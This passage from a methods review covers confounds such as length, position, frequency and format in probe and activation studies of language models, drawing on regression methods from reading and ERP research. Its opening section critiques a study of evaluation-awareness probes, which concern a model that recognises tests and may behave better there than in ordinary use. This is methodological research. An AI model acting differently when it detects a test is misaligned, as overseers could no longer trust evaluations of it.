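Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. It matters for safety because a model that recognizes a test might behave better there than elsewhere. Researchers have trained probes to detect it by comparing benchmark questions with users' chat messages, but the two also differ in format. Benchmark questions often have a fixed layout, such as four answer options, while chat messages are free-form.

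*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* uses a 2×2 design to separate a prompt's purpose (evaluation or ordinary use) from its format (structured or free-form). The structured evaluation prompts came from three benchmarks, MMLU, ARC and GSM8K. The free-form evaluation prompts were the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations. The free-form ordinary prompts were first messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chats. The structured ordinary prompts were suitable chat messages that a language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote as benchmark questions.

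The study matched chat messages to the longer benchmark questions by dividing the questions into 30 bins by length and drawing as many chat messages as there were questions in each bin, which left 1,076 prompts of each kind. It then trained logistic-regression probes on the last token's hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and free-form chat messages. The paired probe was trained on all four groups, so format no longer predicted purpose. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

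| Prompts | Purpose | Length | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | Reference for matching | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual opening lines | Evaluation | Shorter | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chat messages | Ordinary use | Matched | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten chat messages | Ordinary use | Slightly longer | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe detects format. Rewriting the chat messages as benchmark questions raised the share it classified as evaluation from 0% to 94.5%, even though its training data included chat messages from the same collection, labeled as ordinary use. Rewriting them in a formal, academic tone without the structured layout left the share near 0%. Results were almost the same at the other layers.

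The first round of rewriting accidentally included some answers, and the probe classified only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation. Removing the answers raised this to 94–95%, so the leaked answers had partly hidden the format effect.

Length is unlikely to explain this result, but the matching was only partial. The study matched prompts by character count, while the position where activations are read depends on token count. If benchmark questions average 4.0 characters per token and chat messages 4.5, two prompts at the benchmark median of 248 characters have 62 and 55 tokens. The length bins were based on percentiles, so the last bin covered the entire upper tail, and large length differences could remain within it. Matching also favored unusually long chat messages, so the probe did not learn from typical ones. Finally, the last token may differ, since a multiple-choice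 question often ends with an answer option and a chat message with a question mark.

The paired probe provides much weaker evidence that the model represents evaluation itself. All the ordinary prompts came from ShareGPT and none of the evaluation prompts did, so the probe could have learned to recognize ShareGPT's topics. It could also have identified the rewritten messages by DeepSeek's style. Length was another possible cue, because the study matched length only between benchmark questions and chat messages, and the evaluation prompts in the paired training data were shorter within both formats.

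The paired probe's training and test data came from a random 80/20 split of the same four groups. Such a split can put a chat message in the training data and its rewrite in the test data, which lets a probe benefit from familiar content. The test set may also have been small. The error on rewritten messages was 4.8%, 6.0% or 7.2%, depending on the layer, which would fit four, five or six errors among 83 prompts. For six errors in 83, the 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 15%.

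The study also tested the paired probe on new sources, using 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests for testing model safety. The probe classified none of them as evaluation. These prompts imitate real users, so a model might process them as ordinary use. Still, a probe that had learned a general concept of evaluation should probably have flagged at least some of them. A better experiment would train a probe on several benchmarks and chat collections in both formats, matched on token count, and test it on sources absent from training.

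### Word pairs, discourses and lists

Homonyms have one spelling and several unrelated meanings, so an experiment can change the target's meaning while keeping its token the same. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) compared the hidden states of such words in three models. But the target's position varied in their main set of sentences. "Bank" is the second word of "The bank of the river was muddy" and the seventh of "I need to go to the bank to deposit money".

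They checked for position effects in Llama-3.2-3B with reordered sentences, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The table gives the median cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity).

| Layers | Homonym pairs | Same word in reordered sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.483 | 0.113 |
| Middle | 0.546 | 0.223 |
| Late | 0.482 | 0.190 |

Position alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the distances between homonyms. But the reordered sentences contain the same words, while most pairs of homonym sentences have few words in common. A closer control would use "bank" with the same meaning in two unrelated sentences. The distances between homonyms would be evidence of a difference in meaning only if they were larger than the distances in that control.

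Several pairs also break the rule that the distinguishing words must come before the target word. The hidden state at "pen" must be identical in "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs" because no earlier token differs. Likewise, "river" comes after "bank" in "The bank of the river was muddy", so it cannot affect the hidden state at "bank". "The car trunk holds luggage" and "The tree trunk grows tall" avoid both problems.

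Scott and colleagues built a second set with identical target positions for experiments that swap hidden states between sentences. Only 66 to 86 of the 190 candidate homonym pairs met the stricter requirements, depending on the model, compared with 156 to 167 in the main set. Their example sentences, "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", have the target in the same position but again differ only after it.

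Literal and metaphorical uses of a word can also be paired. In *Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Chakrabarti, Johnson-Leung and colleagues (2026) wrote 25 such pairs, including "The weight crushed the box" and "The news crushed her hopes". "Crushed" is the third word in both sentences, and the subject already suggests which meaning applies. But "news" is also more abstract than "weight", so the comparison may partly measure abstractness.

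They projected the target's layer-to-layer changes onto the average difference between metaphorical and literal uses, then calculated an entropy that measures how evenly these changes spread over short and long patterns across the layers. In GPT-2 Medium, the entropy was higher for metaphors at layer positions 5 to 13. The average gap was only 0.017, while the entropy ranged from 2.2 to 3.1.

Chakrabarti and colleagues found no significant difference between simple and complex literal sentences in ten pairs, and they take this as evidence that complexity does not explain the effect. This comes close to the error that Sassenhagen and Alday describe. The paper reports an effect size of *d* = 0.34 for vivid metaphors, which a one-sided test on ten pairs would detect only about a quarter of the time. The comparison was also uneven, because the projection came from the metaphor pairs and not the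 literal ones. A fair control would calculate a new projection for the literal pairs.

Another control used ten triples, each expressing one idea in two metaphors and one literal sentence. The metaphors differed from the literal sentences but not from each other. Sentence length could produce the same pattern if the other triples resemble the published example, in which "She is a lightning bolt" and "She is a speeding bullet" have five words each and "She is very fast" has four.

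Chakrabarti and colleagues also took 200 pairs from a corpus, matching the dictionary form of the target but not its exact position. With the original projection, the effect appeared at layer positions 0 to 4. It moved to positions 5 to 10 only after they recalculated the projection from the new pairs. The two kinds of sentences do seem to differ in some way, but these controls do not show that metaphor causes the difference.

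Researchers can also reuse complete sets of items from reading experiments. In *When Context Misleads*, Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave Dutch and multilingual models 36 short stories in four versions each. In one version of one story, Megan eats a yellow pear but does not eat a green apple, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple. The last sentence is incoherent, but the earlier mention of an apple can make it seem acceptable to readers, an effect called a coherence illusion. The other versions change only which fruit appears where, so length and position stay almost constant.

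The design works well for surprisal at the final "apple". Two versions mention an apple exactly once before it, either as the fruit that Megan ate or as the one she did not eat. Surprisal was lower when she had eaten it, even though that mention was further away. The number of mentions cannot explain this difference, and a recency effect would have produced the opposite result. In a second experiment, Takmaz and colleagues also reversed the order of the two mentions and found no significant effect on surprisal in the Dutch-only models.

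They calculated attention entropy too early, at "again", which comes before the final noun in Dutch. The model had not yet processed the word that makes either story incoherent, so comparing the illusion version with the one that mentions only pears can show only whether the two earlier nouns were different or the same. Calculating attention entropy at the final noun would at least include the word that determines coherence.

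Switching off the 25 attention heads with the largest entropy differences changed the surprisal of "apple" in every version except the one that had not mentioned an apple before. This result also points to repetition.

Takmaz and colleagues also trained a probe to identify the version. They kept all four versions of each story together in either the training set or the test set, so that the probe could not benefit from a familiar story. The best accuracy was 71.9%, compared with 25% by chance, but they chose the training duration using the test data.

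Minimal pairs, sentences that differ in one small respect, can keep the last token constant. He, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, trained probes on the last token of pairs such as "Mice are hurting a waiter" and "Mice was hurting a waiter". Their pairs about meaning, such as "Helmet can absorb shocks" and "Cap can absorb shocks", also end in the same word but differ in a noun, so a researcher would still have to check the nouns' frequency and token count.

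Lists offer the most freedom, since almost any object can go in any position. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) used prompts that assign objects to boxes and then ask which box contains a given object. The prompts were paired so that position and content predicted different answers. When a hidden state is transferred from one prompt to the other, the model should name the first box if the state carries "first in the list", or the box with the hat if it carries "hat". Across 29 tasks, position accounted for 65% of the classifiable answers in Qwen2.5 72B but only 22% in the smallest Gemma 4 model.

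Enouen and Galhotra also trained probes to recover an item's place in a list. The objects need to be in random order, or the probe could predict an item's place from the object itself, for example if hats usually came first. Even in random order, list position correlates with token position, because the third item always comes later in the text than the second. An introduction of random length would weaken that correlation, and varying the length of the entries would weaken it further.

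### A recipe for matching two prompt sets

Suppose a researcher wants to compare 500 prompts that a model fails with 500 that it solves. The failed prompts average 557 tokens and the solved ones 500, with a standard deviation of 100 tokens in each set. The failed prompts also have rarer target words, such as the key term of the question, by half a standard deviation.

1. Decide whether each factor is a confound or a mediator. Matching on a mediator answers a narrower question.

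2. Run each complete prompt, including any system message and chat formatting, through the model's own tokenizer. Record the token count, the read position, the log frequency of the target word and the number of tokens it consists of.

3. Choose the read position. At the last token, match on token count. At an earlier word, match on that word's position instead. Total length then matters only for measurements that use the whole prompt.

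4. Pair each failed prompt with an unused solved prompt whose read position is within 10 tokens and whose target frequency is within 0.2 on a log-10 scale, a factor of 1.6. Discard prompts without a partner. Neither set should contain the longer prompt or the rarer word in most of the pairs.

5. Describe the remaining imbalance with means, standard deviations, Cohen's *d* and the AUROC of each factor alone. Then train a flexible classifier on all the factors together and report its AUROC on held-out pairs, to catch differences in spread or in combinations of factors.

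6. Repeat the random parts of the matching many times and report how much the main result changes.

If length and frequency are normally distributed and independent, the two sets overlap by about 70%, so at most about 350 pairs can remain. The table shows an example report with 340 pairs, using invented numbers. Frequency is the log-10 count per million tokens.

| Factor | Failed, mean (SD) | Solved, mean (SD) | *d* before | *d* after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
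|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token count and read position | 530 (89) | 528 (90) | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Target frequency | 1.43 (0.63) | 1.46 (0.63) | −0.50 | −0.05 | 0.36 | 0.49 |

The report should also describe the discarded prompts. In this example, the 160 discarded failures average 614 tokens and the 160 discarded successes average 441, so the result provides little evidence about the longest failures or the shortest successes.

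The signs of the differences within pairs also matter. If every failed prompt were exactly 10 tokens longer than its partner, *d* would be only about 0.11, but the failed prompt would be longer in every pair. Swapping some partners can fix this. Any remaining imbalance should be included in the final analysis as a covariate.

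## Regression methods from reading and brain-potential research

Regression controls for covariates by estimating the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. It is often the only option with natural text, because the researcher cannot choose the words. Some studies of word recognition include 18 or 19 word properties, and Wurm and Fisicaro (2014), in *What residualizing predictors in regression analyses does*, consider it practically impossible to match words on all but one or two of them. But regression only works if the effects have the shape the researcher assumed and the covariates are accurate. Activations meet some of these assumptions better than human data do, and others worse.

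### Position and frequency together

Rare words enlarge the N400 mainly near the start of a sentence, so a regression needs more than one term for frequency and another for position. The simplest solution is to add their product:

*y* = β₀ + β₁*F* + β₂*P* + β₃*FP*

Here *y* is the size of the N400, *F* is the word's rarity (minus its log frequency) and *P* is its position, counted from zero. One more unit of rarity changes *y* by β₁ + β₃*P*. With the invented values β₁ = 2 microvolts and β₃ = −0.2, it adds 2 microvolts at the first word and nothing at the eleventh. If positions are evenly spread over these eleven words, a regression without the product *FP* would estimate 1 microvolt at every position, too little at the start and too much at the end. If rare target words come early in the sentence in one condition and late in the other, this error could look like an effect of the condition.

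In brain-potential studies, a word's position may only be a proxy for context. *On the predictability of event boundaries in discourse* cites a 2006 study by Dambacher and colleagues in which a word's predictability explained the N400 better than its position did. In *Understanding words in context*, a study of children and adults listening to stories, frequency had no reliable effect on the N400 once the regression included predictability. Rare words still produced a prolonged negative voltage at the front of the scalp, regardless of how predictable they were.

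Kretzschmar and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociating Word Frequency and Predictability Effects*, call it a puzzle that word frequency affects eye-fixation times throughout normal reading even though its effect on the N400 largely disappears. An interaction found in one measurement may therefore be absent from another.

A language model's surprisal should behave like the N400, because surprisal starts out close to negative log frequency and depends less on frequency as context accumulates. The norm of a hidden state need not follow this pattern, so researchers should test the interaction between frequency and position separately for each kind of activation.

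### Regression-based ERPs

An ordinary ERP is already a very simple regression. Urbach and Portnoy (2021), in *fitgrid*, explain an observation by Smith and Kutas, who noticed that the average voltage at time *t* equals the estimated constant in

*y*(*t*) = β₀(*t*) + ε(*t*)

because the mean is the constant with the smallest squared error. In 2015 Smith and Kutas built a method on this, the regression-based ERP, which adds predictors such as word frequency and position:

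*y*(*t*) = β₀(*t*) + β₁(*t*)*x*₁ + β₂(*t*)*x*₂ + … + ε(*t*)

The researcher fits this regression separately at every time sample. A recording that runs from 200 milliseconds before a word to 800 milliseconds after it, at 500 samples per second, requires 500 regressions per electrode. The 500 values of β₁ form a curve that shows when frequency affects the voltage. *Referential Chains Reveal Predictive Processes and Form-to-Function Mapping* notes that averaging and regression give identical results in a perfectly controlled experiment but considerably different results for natural text.

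Regression also removes the need to divide a continuous variable into "low" and "high" groups. *Regression analyses of event-related brain potentials dissociate general reading experience*, for example, uses readers' knowledge scores directly instead of splitting readers at the median. A study of activations can use token counts the same way. Researchers should first subtract the mean from each predictor, because β₀ is the expected value when all predictors are zero, and no token has a frequency or average position of zero.

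With activations, layers can replace time samples, and hidden-state entries can replace electrodes. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers and 2,560 entries, so it requires 92,160 regressions at each read position. At a threshold of 5%, about 4,600 of them would be significant by chance, so the analysis needs a strict correction for multiple tests.

The error term, ε, also has a different meaning for language models. In an ERP study, ε is largely background brain activity, which averages out when the researcher repeats a stimulus. Identical runs of a language model barely differ, so ε contains everything about the prompt that the predictors leave out, and some of that may correlate with the label.

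### Subject and item terms

Mixed-effects models account for repeated measurements of the same item or participant by giving each its own level. Baayen, Davidson and Bates popularized this approach among psycholinguists in 2008. *Retrieval (N400) and integration (P600) in expectation-based comprehension* combines it with regression-based ERPs by fitting the following model at each electrode and time point:

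*y*ₛᵢ = β₀ + *S*₀ₛ + *I*₀ᵢ + (β₁ + *S*₁ₛ + *I*₁ᵢ)*x*ₛᵢ + εₛᵢ

*S*₀ₛ is how far subject *s* lies above or below the average, and *I*₀ᵢ is the corresponding deviation for item *i*. The random slopes *S*₁ₛ and *I*₁ᵢ let the effect of *x* vary between subjects and between items. The model treats all these deviations as draws from normal distributions and estimates the spread of those distributions, rather than estimating each deviation freely.

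Barr and colleagues argued in 2013 that a hypothesis test should include all the random slopes that the design allows. A regression without item slopes doesn't account for variation in the effect between items, so its standard error can be too small.

Many researchers leave out random slopes because complex models can be hard to fit. Portillo López (2026), in *From Exposure to Expectation*, analyzed 46,442 reading times from 45 Chilean readers, covering 888 different words. The model included random intercepts for readers and words but no random slopes, to keep the estimates stable. Omitting the slopes probably made the p-values somewhat too small.

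A regression on activations can also include item terms if each item has several measurements, for example from different filler texts or models. With only one activation per prompt, the regression cannot separate the item's own level from the error. It can still include a term for the target word if several prompts share that word.

When these regressions are applied to language models, the terms for subjects become terms for models or for training seeds, the random starting points of otherwise identical training runs. Few studies have enough of either to estimate how much they vary. With five seeds, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. Models from one family also share training text, so they are less independent than a random sample of readers.

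When models are treated as subjects, a subject term works for norms, entropies and probe scores, which exist in every model, but not for individual activation entries. Electrodes have the same place on every scalp, but entry 588 in one model has no counterpart in a model trained from another seed.

### Curved effects

Most position effects in the earlier derivations are nonlinear. For example, if a head's attention entropy is exactly ln *t* at positions 1 to 1,000, a straight line fitted to it explains about 75% of the variance. But the line predicts 4.4 nats at position 10, where the actual value is 2.3, and it is 0.4 nats too low at position 333. A comparison between very short and medium-length prompts would include both errors.

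Using log position would solve the problem in this example. When the shape is unknown, a generalized additive model can estimate it with a smooth term:

*y* = β₀ + *f*(*P*) + ε, where *f*(*P*) = Σ *c*ₖ*b*ₖ(*P*)

The *b*ₖ are simple curves that each cover part of the range, and the fit usually penalizes sharp bends. *Brain responses vary in duration* recommends smooth terms in regression-based ERPs because brain activity rarely changes in proportion to a covariate.

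Smooth terms also improve the N400 model above. Extending the straight-line interaction past the eleventh word would predict that rare words produce a smaller N400 than common ones. Replacing β₁ + β₃*P* with a smooth curve lets the frequency effect fall to zero and stay there.

Researchers need to exclude the first token or give it its own term in the regression, because a smooth curve cannot follow a norm that drops by a factor of 1,000 from the first token to the second.

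A fitted curve can't make up for a lack of overlap between two groups. If all the failed prompts have more than 450 tokens and all the solved ones have fewer, the regression has to extrapolate the position effect to compare them. Matching would reveal the problem by leaving no pairs, but a regression still produces an estimate and a p-value.

### Spillover and overlapping responses

A difficult word can slow down the reading of the words after it, an effect called spillover. Researchers usually control for it by including the properties of earlier words. *On the Proper Treatment of Tokenization in Psycholinguistics* (2024), for example, uses the length, log frequency and surprisal of the previous two regions of text:

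RT*ₜ* = β₀ + Σⱼ (*a*ⱼ length*ₜ₋*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ frequency*ₜ₋*ⱼ + *c*ⱼ surprisal*ₜ₋*ⱼ) + ε, with *j* = 0, 1, 2

A regression on human reading times usually needs predictors only for the current word and the one before it. Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages*, found that each bit of surprisal adds 2 to 4 milliseconds to the reading time of the current word. The surprisal of the word two places earlier had no obvious effect.

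Brain responses also overlap physically. Readers move their eyes about four times a second, but the response to one word can last up to a second, so an electrode records several responses at once. Deconvolution separates them by modeling the continuous recording as a sum:

EEG(*t*) = Σᵢ *h*(*t* − *t*ᵢ) + ε(*t*)

The regression estimates the response to a single event, using one column for each delay after the event. In *Temporal scaling of human scalp-recorded potentials*, each response covers one second with 200 columns. The intervals between events have to vary. If a word appeared exactly every 500 milliseconds, nobody could tell the response 600 milliseconds after one word from the response 100 milliseconds after the next. Ehinger and Dimigen's Unfold toolbox (2019) combines this kind of regression, called deconvolution, with smooth terms.

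Shain and Schuler developed a version for reading times in which a neural network learns how a word's effect depends on the time since it was read, so the researcher does not have to decide how many earlier words to include. In *Word Frequency and Predictability Dissociate in Naturalistic Reading*, Shain (2024) applied it to more than 2.2 million reading times from six datasets. The effects of frequency and surprisal were strongest on the current word and faded over about 500 to 1,000 milliseconds.

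Deconvolution has no direct counterpart for activations, because each token has its own hidden state and recording does not mix them. Earlier tokens still influence later ones through attention, but a researcher can calculate each visible token's contribution to a head's output exactly from the attention weights and value vectors. This influence also does not fade with distance along a fixed curve. A head may attend mostly to a token 400 places back in one prompt and to the previous token in the next.

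Spillover predictors, which describe earlier tokens, still help, but a window of two tokens is arbitrary for a transformer. It seems sensible to add the average log frequency of all earlier tokens, or to choose the window that best predicts held-out activations. But if a prompt's difficulty comes from its earlier words, the properties of those words are mediators, and controlling for them would remove part of the effect of difficulty.

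### Residualized predictors

Frequency, length and surprisal correlate with each other, and many researchers have tried to separate such predictors by residualizing one of them. For example, they predict word length from frequency and put only the leftover part of length into the main regression. Wurm and Fisicaro found examples in at least a dozen papers published in three leading journals in 2012. They showed that residualizing doesn't change the result for the residualized predictor, only the result for the other one.

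The demonstration uses data from ten people who each read seven sentences. Reading time in seconds depends on the number of words and the number of new arguments, roughly the people and things the sentence introduces. The two counts correlate at 0.70.

| Regression | Effect per word | Effect per new argument | Standard error for arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each predictor alone | 0.437 | 1.512 | 0.477 |
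| Both together | 0.317 | 0.664 | 0.424 |
| Both, with word count residualized on arguments | 0.317 | 1.512 | 0.305 |

The effect per word is the same in the last two rows. The effect of new arguments, which was not significant when both predictors competed, is now five times its standard error. A little algebra shows why. If *w* is the number of words, *n* the number of new arguments and *a* the slope for predicting words from arguments, then

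*b*(*w* − *an*) + *cn* = *bw* + (*c* − *ab*)*n*

The two regressions make identical predictions, so *b* stays the same and *c* equals the original coefficient plus *ab*. The variance that the two predictors share now counts entirely toward new arguments, so the result for new arguments, as Wurm and Fisicaro put it, controls for nothing.

Residualizing a predictor can change which findings are significant. In simulations with 100 items, residualizing the stronger of two predictors raised the chance of detecting the weaker one by 40 percentage points when the predictors correlated at 0.35, and by 56 points when they correlated at 0.75.

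*Processing at Phrase Boundaries During Self-Paced Reading* shows the limits of the technique. Surprisal and log frequency correlated at −0.77, and including both made the estimates unstable. Residualizing surprisal did not help, as expected algebraically for the surprisal coefficient. The study therefore dropped surprisal, so any effect the two share appears as an effect of frequency.

For activations, residualizing prompt length on the label is dangerous. The regression then attributes all the variance that label and length share to the label, so it no longer controls for length even though it includes a length variable. Residualizing the activation on length but leaving the label unchanged underestimates a true label effect, by 36% if label and length have a correlation of 0.6. Entering the original label and length in one regression avoids both errors.

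### Noisy covariates

Adding a covariate to a regression removes confounding only to the extent that the covariate measures the confounder accurately. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) shows that controlling for an imprecise measurement can lead to a false positive rate close to 100%, and the problem gets worse with larger samples.

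Suppose an activation *Y* has a correlation of 0.6 with a token's true log frequency and depends on nothing else the researcher has measured. Suppose also that a property *X*, such as how abstract the word is, has a correlation of 0.5 with true log frequency but no effect of its own on *Y*. *X* and *Y* then have a correlation of 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.30.

The researcher controls for a frequency count *M* from a substitute corpus, which correlates with the true log frequency at 0.9. If its errors are random, *M* correlates with *X* at 0.45 and with *Y* at 0.54. With all variables standardized, the coefficient of *X* is

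(0.30 − 0.45 × 0.54) / (1 − 0.45²) = 0.07

It should be zero. The control has removed about three quarters of the false effect, and enough data will make the remainder significant. The table gives the chance of a significant result at the 5% level.

| Correlation of measured with true frequency | Coefficient of *X* | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect control) | 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
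| 0.9 | 0.07 | 12% | 67% | nearly 100% |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 43% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0 (useless control) | 0.30 | 86% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Activation studies are especially likely to find tiny effects statistically significant because recording 10,000 tokens is easy. The size of the coefficient is therefore more informative than its p-value in these studies.

When only the covariate is noisy, as in the example above, more noise always leaves more confounding. Westfall and Yarkoni found the most false positives at moderate reliability, which might suggest that a very poor covariate does less harm than a mediocre one. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* shows that this pattern is an artifact, using a derivation in which the property of interest and the confounder can differ in reliability. If both become noisier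 together, the property of interest eventually stops correlating with anything, so false positives become rarer.

Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which include the reliability of each measurement. A researcher can estimate the reliability of frequency counts by comparing two corpora. Portillo López used two Spanish frequency norms that correlate at 0.95, so if their errors were independent, each would correlate with the underlying frequency at about √0.95, or 0.97. But two corpora can share errors, which makes the estimate too high. For instance, both may lack the computer code that a model saw in training.

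Token position and prompt length do not have this problem because the tokenizer counts them exactly. But modeling their effects with the wrong shape has similar consequences. If the true effect of length is logarithmic and the regression fits a straight line, some of that effect remains and can be wrongly attributed to the label.

### Surprisal and frequency in reading times

Psycholinguists have long disagreed about whether frequency affects reading separately from predictability. "Cauldron" is rarer than "beer" but more predictable after "She stirred the boiling". Some hold that readers take longer to retrieve rare words from memory, whatever the context. Others hold that rarity only seems to slow reading because rare words are usually less predictable, so surprisal should explain the whole effect.

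Earlier studies disagreed about whether frequency improves predictions of reading times once the analysis includes surprisal. Shain (2019) found that it did not. Goodkind and Bicknell (2021), in *Local word statistics affect reading times independently of surprisal*, found that it did, along with the statistics of short word sequences. A larger study by Shain (2024) used surprisal from GPT-2 and tested every model on reading times held out from training. Frequency improved the predictions beyond surprisal in 10 of 11 comparisons, surprisal improved them beyond frequency in 9, and the two interacted in only one.

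So both have an effect of their own, but this does not settle which matters more. Opedal, Chodroff and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Context in Reading Time Prediction*, argue that earlier work overstated the role of context. They start from pointwise mutual information (PMI), the log of how much more likely a word is in its context than overall. If υ is minus the log of the word's overall probability and ι is its surprisal, PMI is υ − ι, and any regression on frequency and surprisal can be rewritten:

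β₁υ + β₂ι = (β₁ + β₂)υ − β₂(υ − ι)

In an invented example, reading time increases by 1 millisecond per unit of υ and 3 milliseconds per unit of ι, so the effect of frequency looks a third as large as that of context. If the regression uses PMI instead of surprisal, the effect of frequency becomes 4 and that of context becomes −3. Both regressions predict the same reading times, so we can't use the data to choose between the two descriptions.

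Opedal and colleagues then residualized surprisal, removing everything that frequency can predict. They answered Wurm and Fisicaro that they wanted frequency to receive the shared variance. They also compared explained variance instead of coefficients, since residualizing would not change the coefficient of surprisal.

The effect of the decision depends on the correlation between frequency and surprisal, which was 0.57 in their data. The table also uses invented correlations with reading time of 0.50 for frequency and 0.45 for surprisal. In every row, frequency and surprisal together explain 29% of the variance in reading time.

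| Treatment of the shared variance | Frequency | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| All to surprisal | 9% | 20% |
| Half to each | 17% | 12% |
| All to frequency | 25% | 4% |

In eye-tracking data from 11 languages, context explained much less variance after the adjustment. Some of this drop was inevitable, because the adjustment takes shared variance away from surprisal. The reverse analysis is more convincing. Opedal and colleagues gave the shared variance to surprisal instead, and frequency still explained more in most languages.

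The quality of the frequency counts also matters. Opedal and colleagues took surprisal from the language model mGPT and frequency from a separate word list. In *Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics*, Hopton, Re and colleagues (2026) instead estimated each word's frequency from text sampled from mGPT. The change can be large for individual words. After "The soup was seasoned with", "salt" and "coriander" have almost the same PMI with the word list, 11.7 and 11.5, but 16.7 and 22.9 with the estimates from mGPT. With the new estimates, several predictors contributed significantly more or less to reading times, though frequency again predicted reading times better than surprisal did.

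Sampling text from a model could also provide token frequencies when its training text is secret. But estimating the frequencies of rare tokens requires very large samples, and taking the log of a noisy estimate makes tokens look rarer on average than they are. Chat models are a poor source because their later training moves their output away from the frequencies in the original text.

Part of the separate frequency effect may arise because surprisal is an imperfect measure of what readers expect. GPT-2 can use up to 1,024 tokens of context exactly, while readers forget some of what they have read, so frequency could reflect expectations that GPT-2's surprisal misses. Shain found some support for this, because surprisal based on only the previous word also improved predictions across the datasets as a whole. A study of a language model's own activations avoids this error, since the researcher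 can calculate the model's surprisal exactly.

How much surprisal adds to frequency and length also depends on the outcome being predicted. Portillo López found that surprisal predicts adult reading times beyond frequency and length, but for the age at which children learn Spanish nouns, it adds at most 1.1 percentage points to the 37.5% of variance that frequency and length explain.

Researchers who ask how much of an activation difference comes from length face the same decision about how to assign the part that length and the label explain jointly. They can report what length and the label each add when entered last in the regression, and report the shared part separately. A conclusion that holds whether the shared part is assigned to length or to the label is much safer than one that depends on the order of entry.

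### What carries over to activations

| Method | Use with activations | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction of position and frequency | Carries over | May differ between kinds of activation |
| Regression-based ERPs | One regression per entry and layer | Tens of thousands of tests, and the error is not random noise |
| Item terms | Carry over | Need several measurements per item |
| Subject terms | Become terms for models or training seeds | Few models, related training text, and no matching entries |
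| Smooth position terms | Carry over | First token needs its own term, and the groups must overlap in length |
| Spillover predictors | Properties of earlier tokens | Influence can come from any distance |
| Deconvolution | No direct counterpart | Earlier tokens influence later ones through attention, with weights that change from prompt to prompt |
| Correction for measurement error | Needed for token frequency | Two corpora can share the same errors |
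| Comparing both assignments of shared variance | Carries over | Cannot show which factor is the cause |

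## Regression adjustment of probes and uncertainty scores

The regressions in the previous section predict an activation from properties of the text. A probe instead predicts a label from activations, so adding length as a covariate no longer controls for it. If a researcher gives the probe the token count as an extra input, the AUROC will usually rise, but the researcher can't tell from the result whether length or the hidden state was responsible. Researchers therefore subtract the effect of length from the hidden states before training the probe, or from an uncertainty score before evaluating it.

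### Residualizing inside each training fold

To test a probe, researchers repeatedly split the prompts into a training part and a test part. Each split is a fold, and the regression on length has to happen separately inside each one:

1. Using only the training prompts, fit a line *aⱼ* + *bⱼn* to each hidden-state entry *j*, where *n* is the token count.
2. Subtract *aⱼ* + *bⱼn* from that entry in the training and test prompts, with the same *aⱼ* and *bⱼ* for both.
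3. Train the probe on the training residuals and calculate its AUROC on the test residuals.
4. Split the prompts again and refit every line.

In the training data, each residual is now uncorrelated with length. A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of residuals, so it is uncorrelated with length too, whatever weights the probe learns.

Running the regression once on all the prompts lets the test prompts influence the training data, even though the regression never uses the labels, and this can push a probe below chance. Suppose every failed prompt has 600 tokens and every solved one has 500. Regressing on length over the whole dataset makes the two groups' averages identical in every entry of the activation vector. If the failed prompts average 0.1 higher than the solved ones in some entry in the 80% of the data used for training, they must average 0.4 lower in the remaining 20%, because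 the overall difference is zero. The probe therefore learns a difference that is reversed in the test data.

Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, found this bias when predicting the gender of 217 people from brain scans. Brain size correlated with gender at about 0.6, and after they regressed brain size out of the whole dataset, some predictions were significantly worse than chance. In simulations, the bias grew with the number of features and with the correlation between confound and label. Hidden states have thousands of features, so the same kind of regression could make a probe's AUROC collapse and lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that the probe had only detected length.

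Fitting the regression inside each fold removed the bias in both the brain data and the simulations. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* also compared the two procedures on brain scans and found that the fold-wise version gave a better estimate of performance on new data. The order of normalization and regression made no difference. *Family lexicon* uses the fold-wise method to remove the effect of name length from brain recordings, because the names were of people and places that participants knew personally and the researchers could not choose them in advance.

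Snoek and colleagues also tested matching after data collection, by dropping participants until brain size and gender were nearly uncorrelated. For one type of scan, this left 117 of the 217 participants. Prediction often improved, even though less data and no help from brain size should have made it harder. The procedure tended to discard people who were hard to classify. Researchers who match prompts from an existing pool could have the same problem, so they should also test the probe on the discarded prompts, where a much lower AUROC would be a warning sign.

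### Predicting code correctness

Di Cicco used fold-wise residualization in the study of programming tasks described earlier. Qwen3-4B solved 178 of the 444 tasks at the first attempt and failed 266. For each of 50 random splits, Di Cicco fitted the length regressions on the training tasks, standardized the residuals, kept the directions that contain 95% of their variance, and trained a logistic regression. Di Cicco also used only the training tasks to choose the layer, from 29 to 36.

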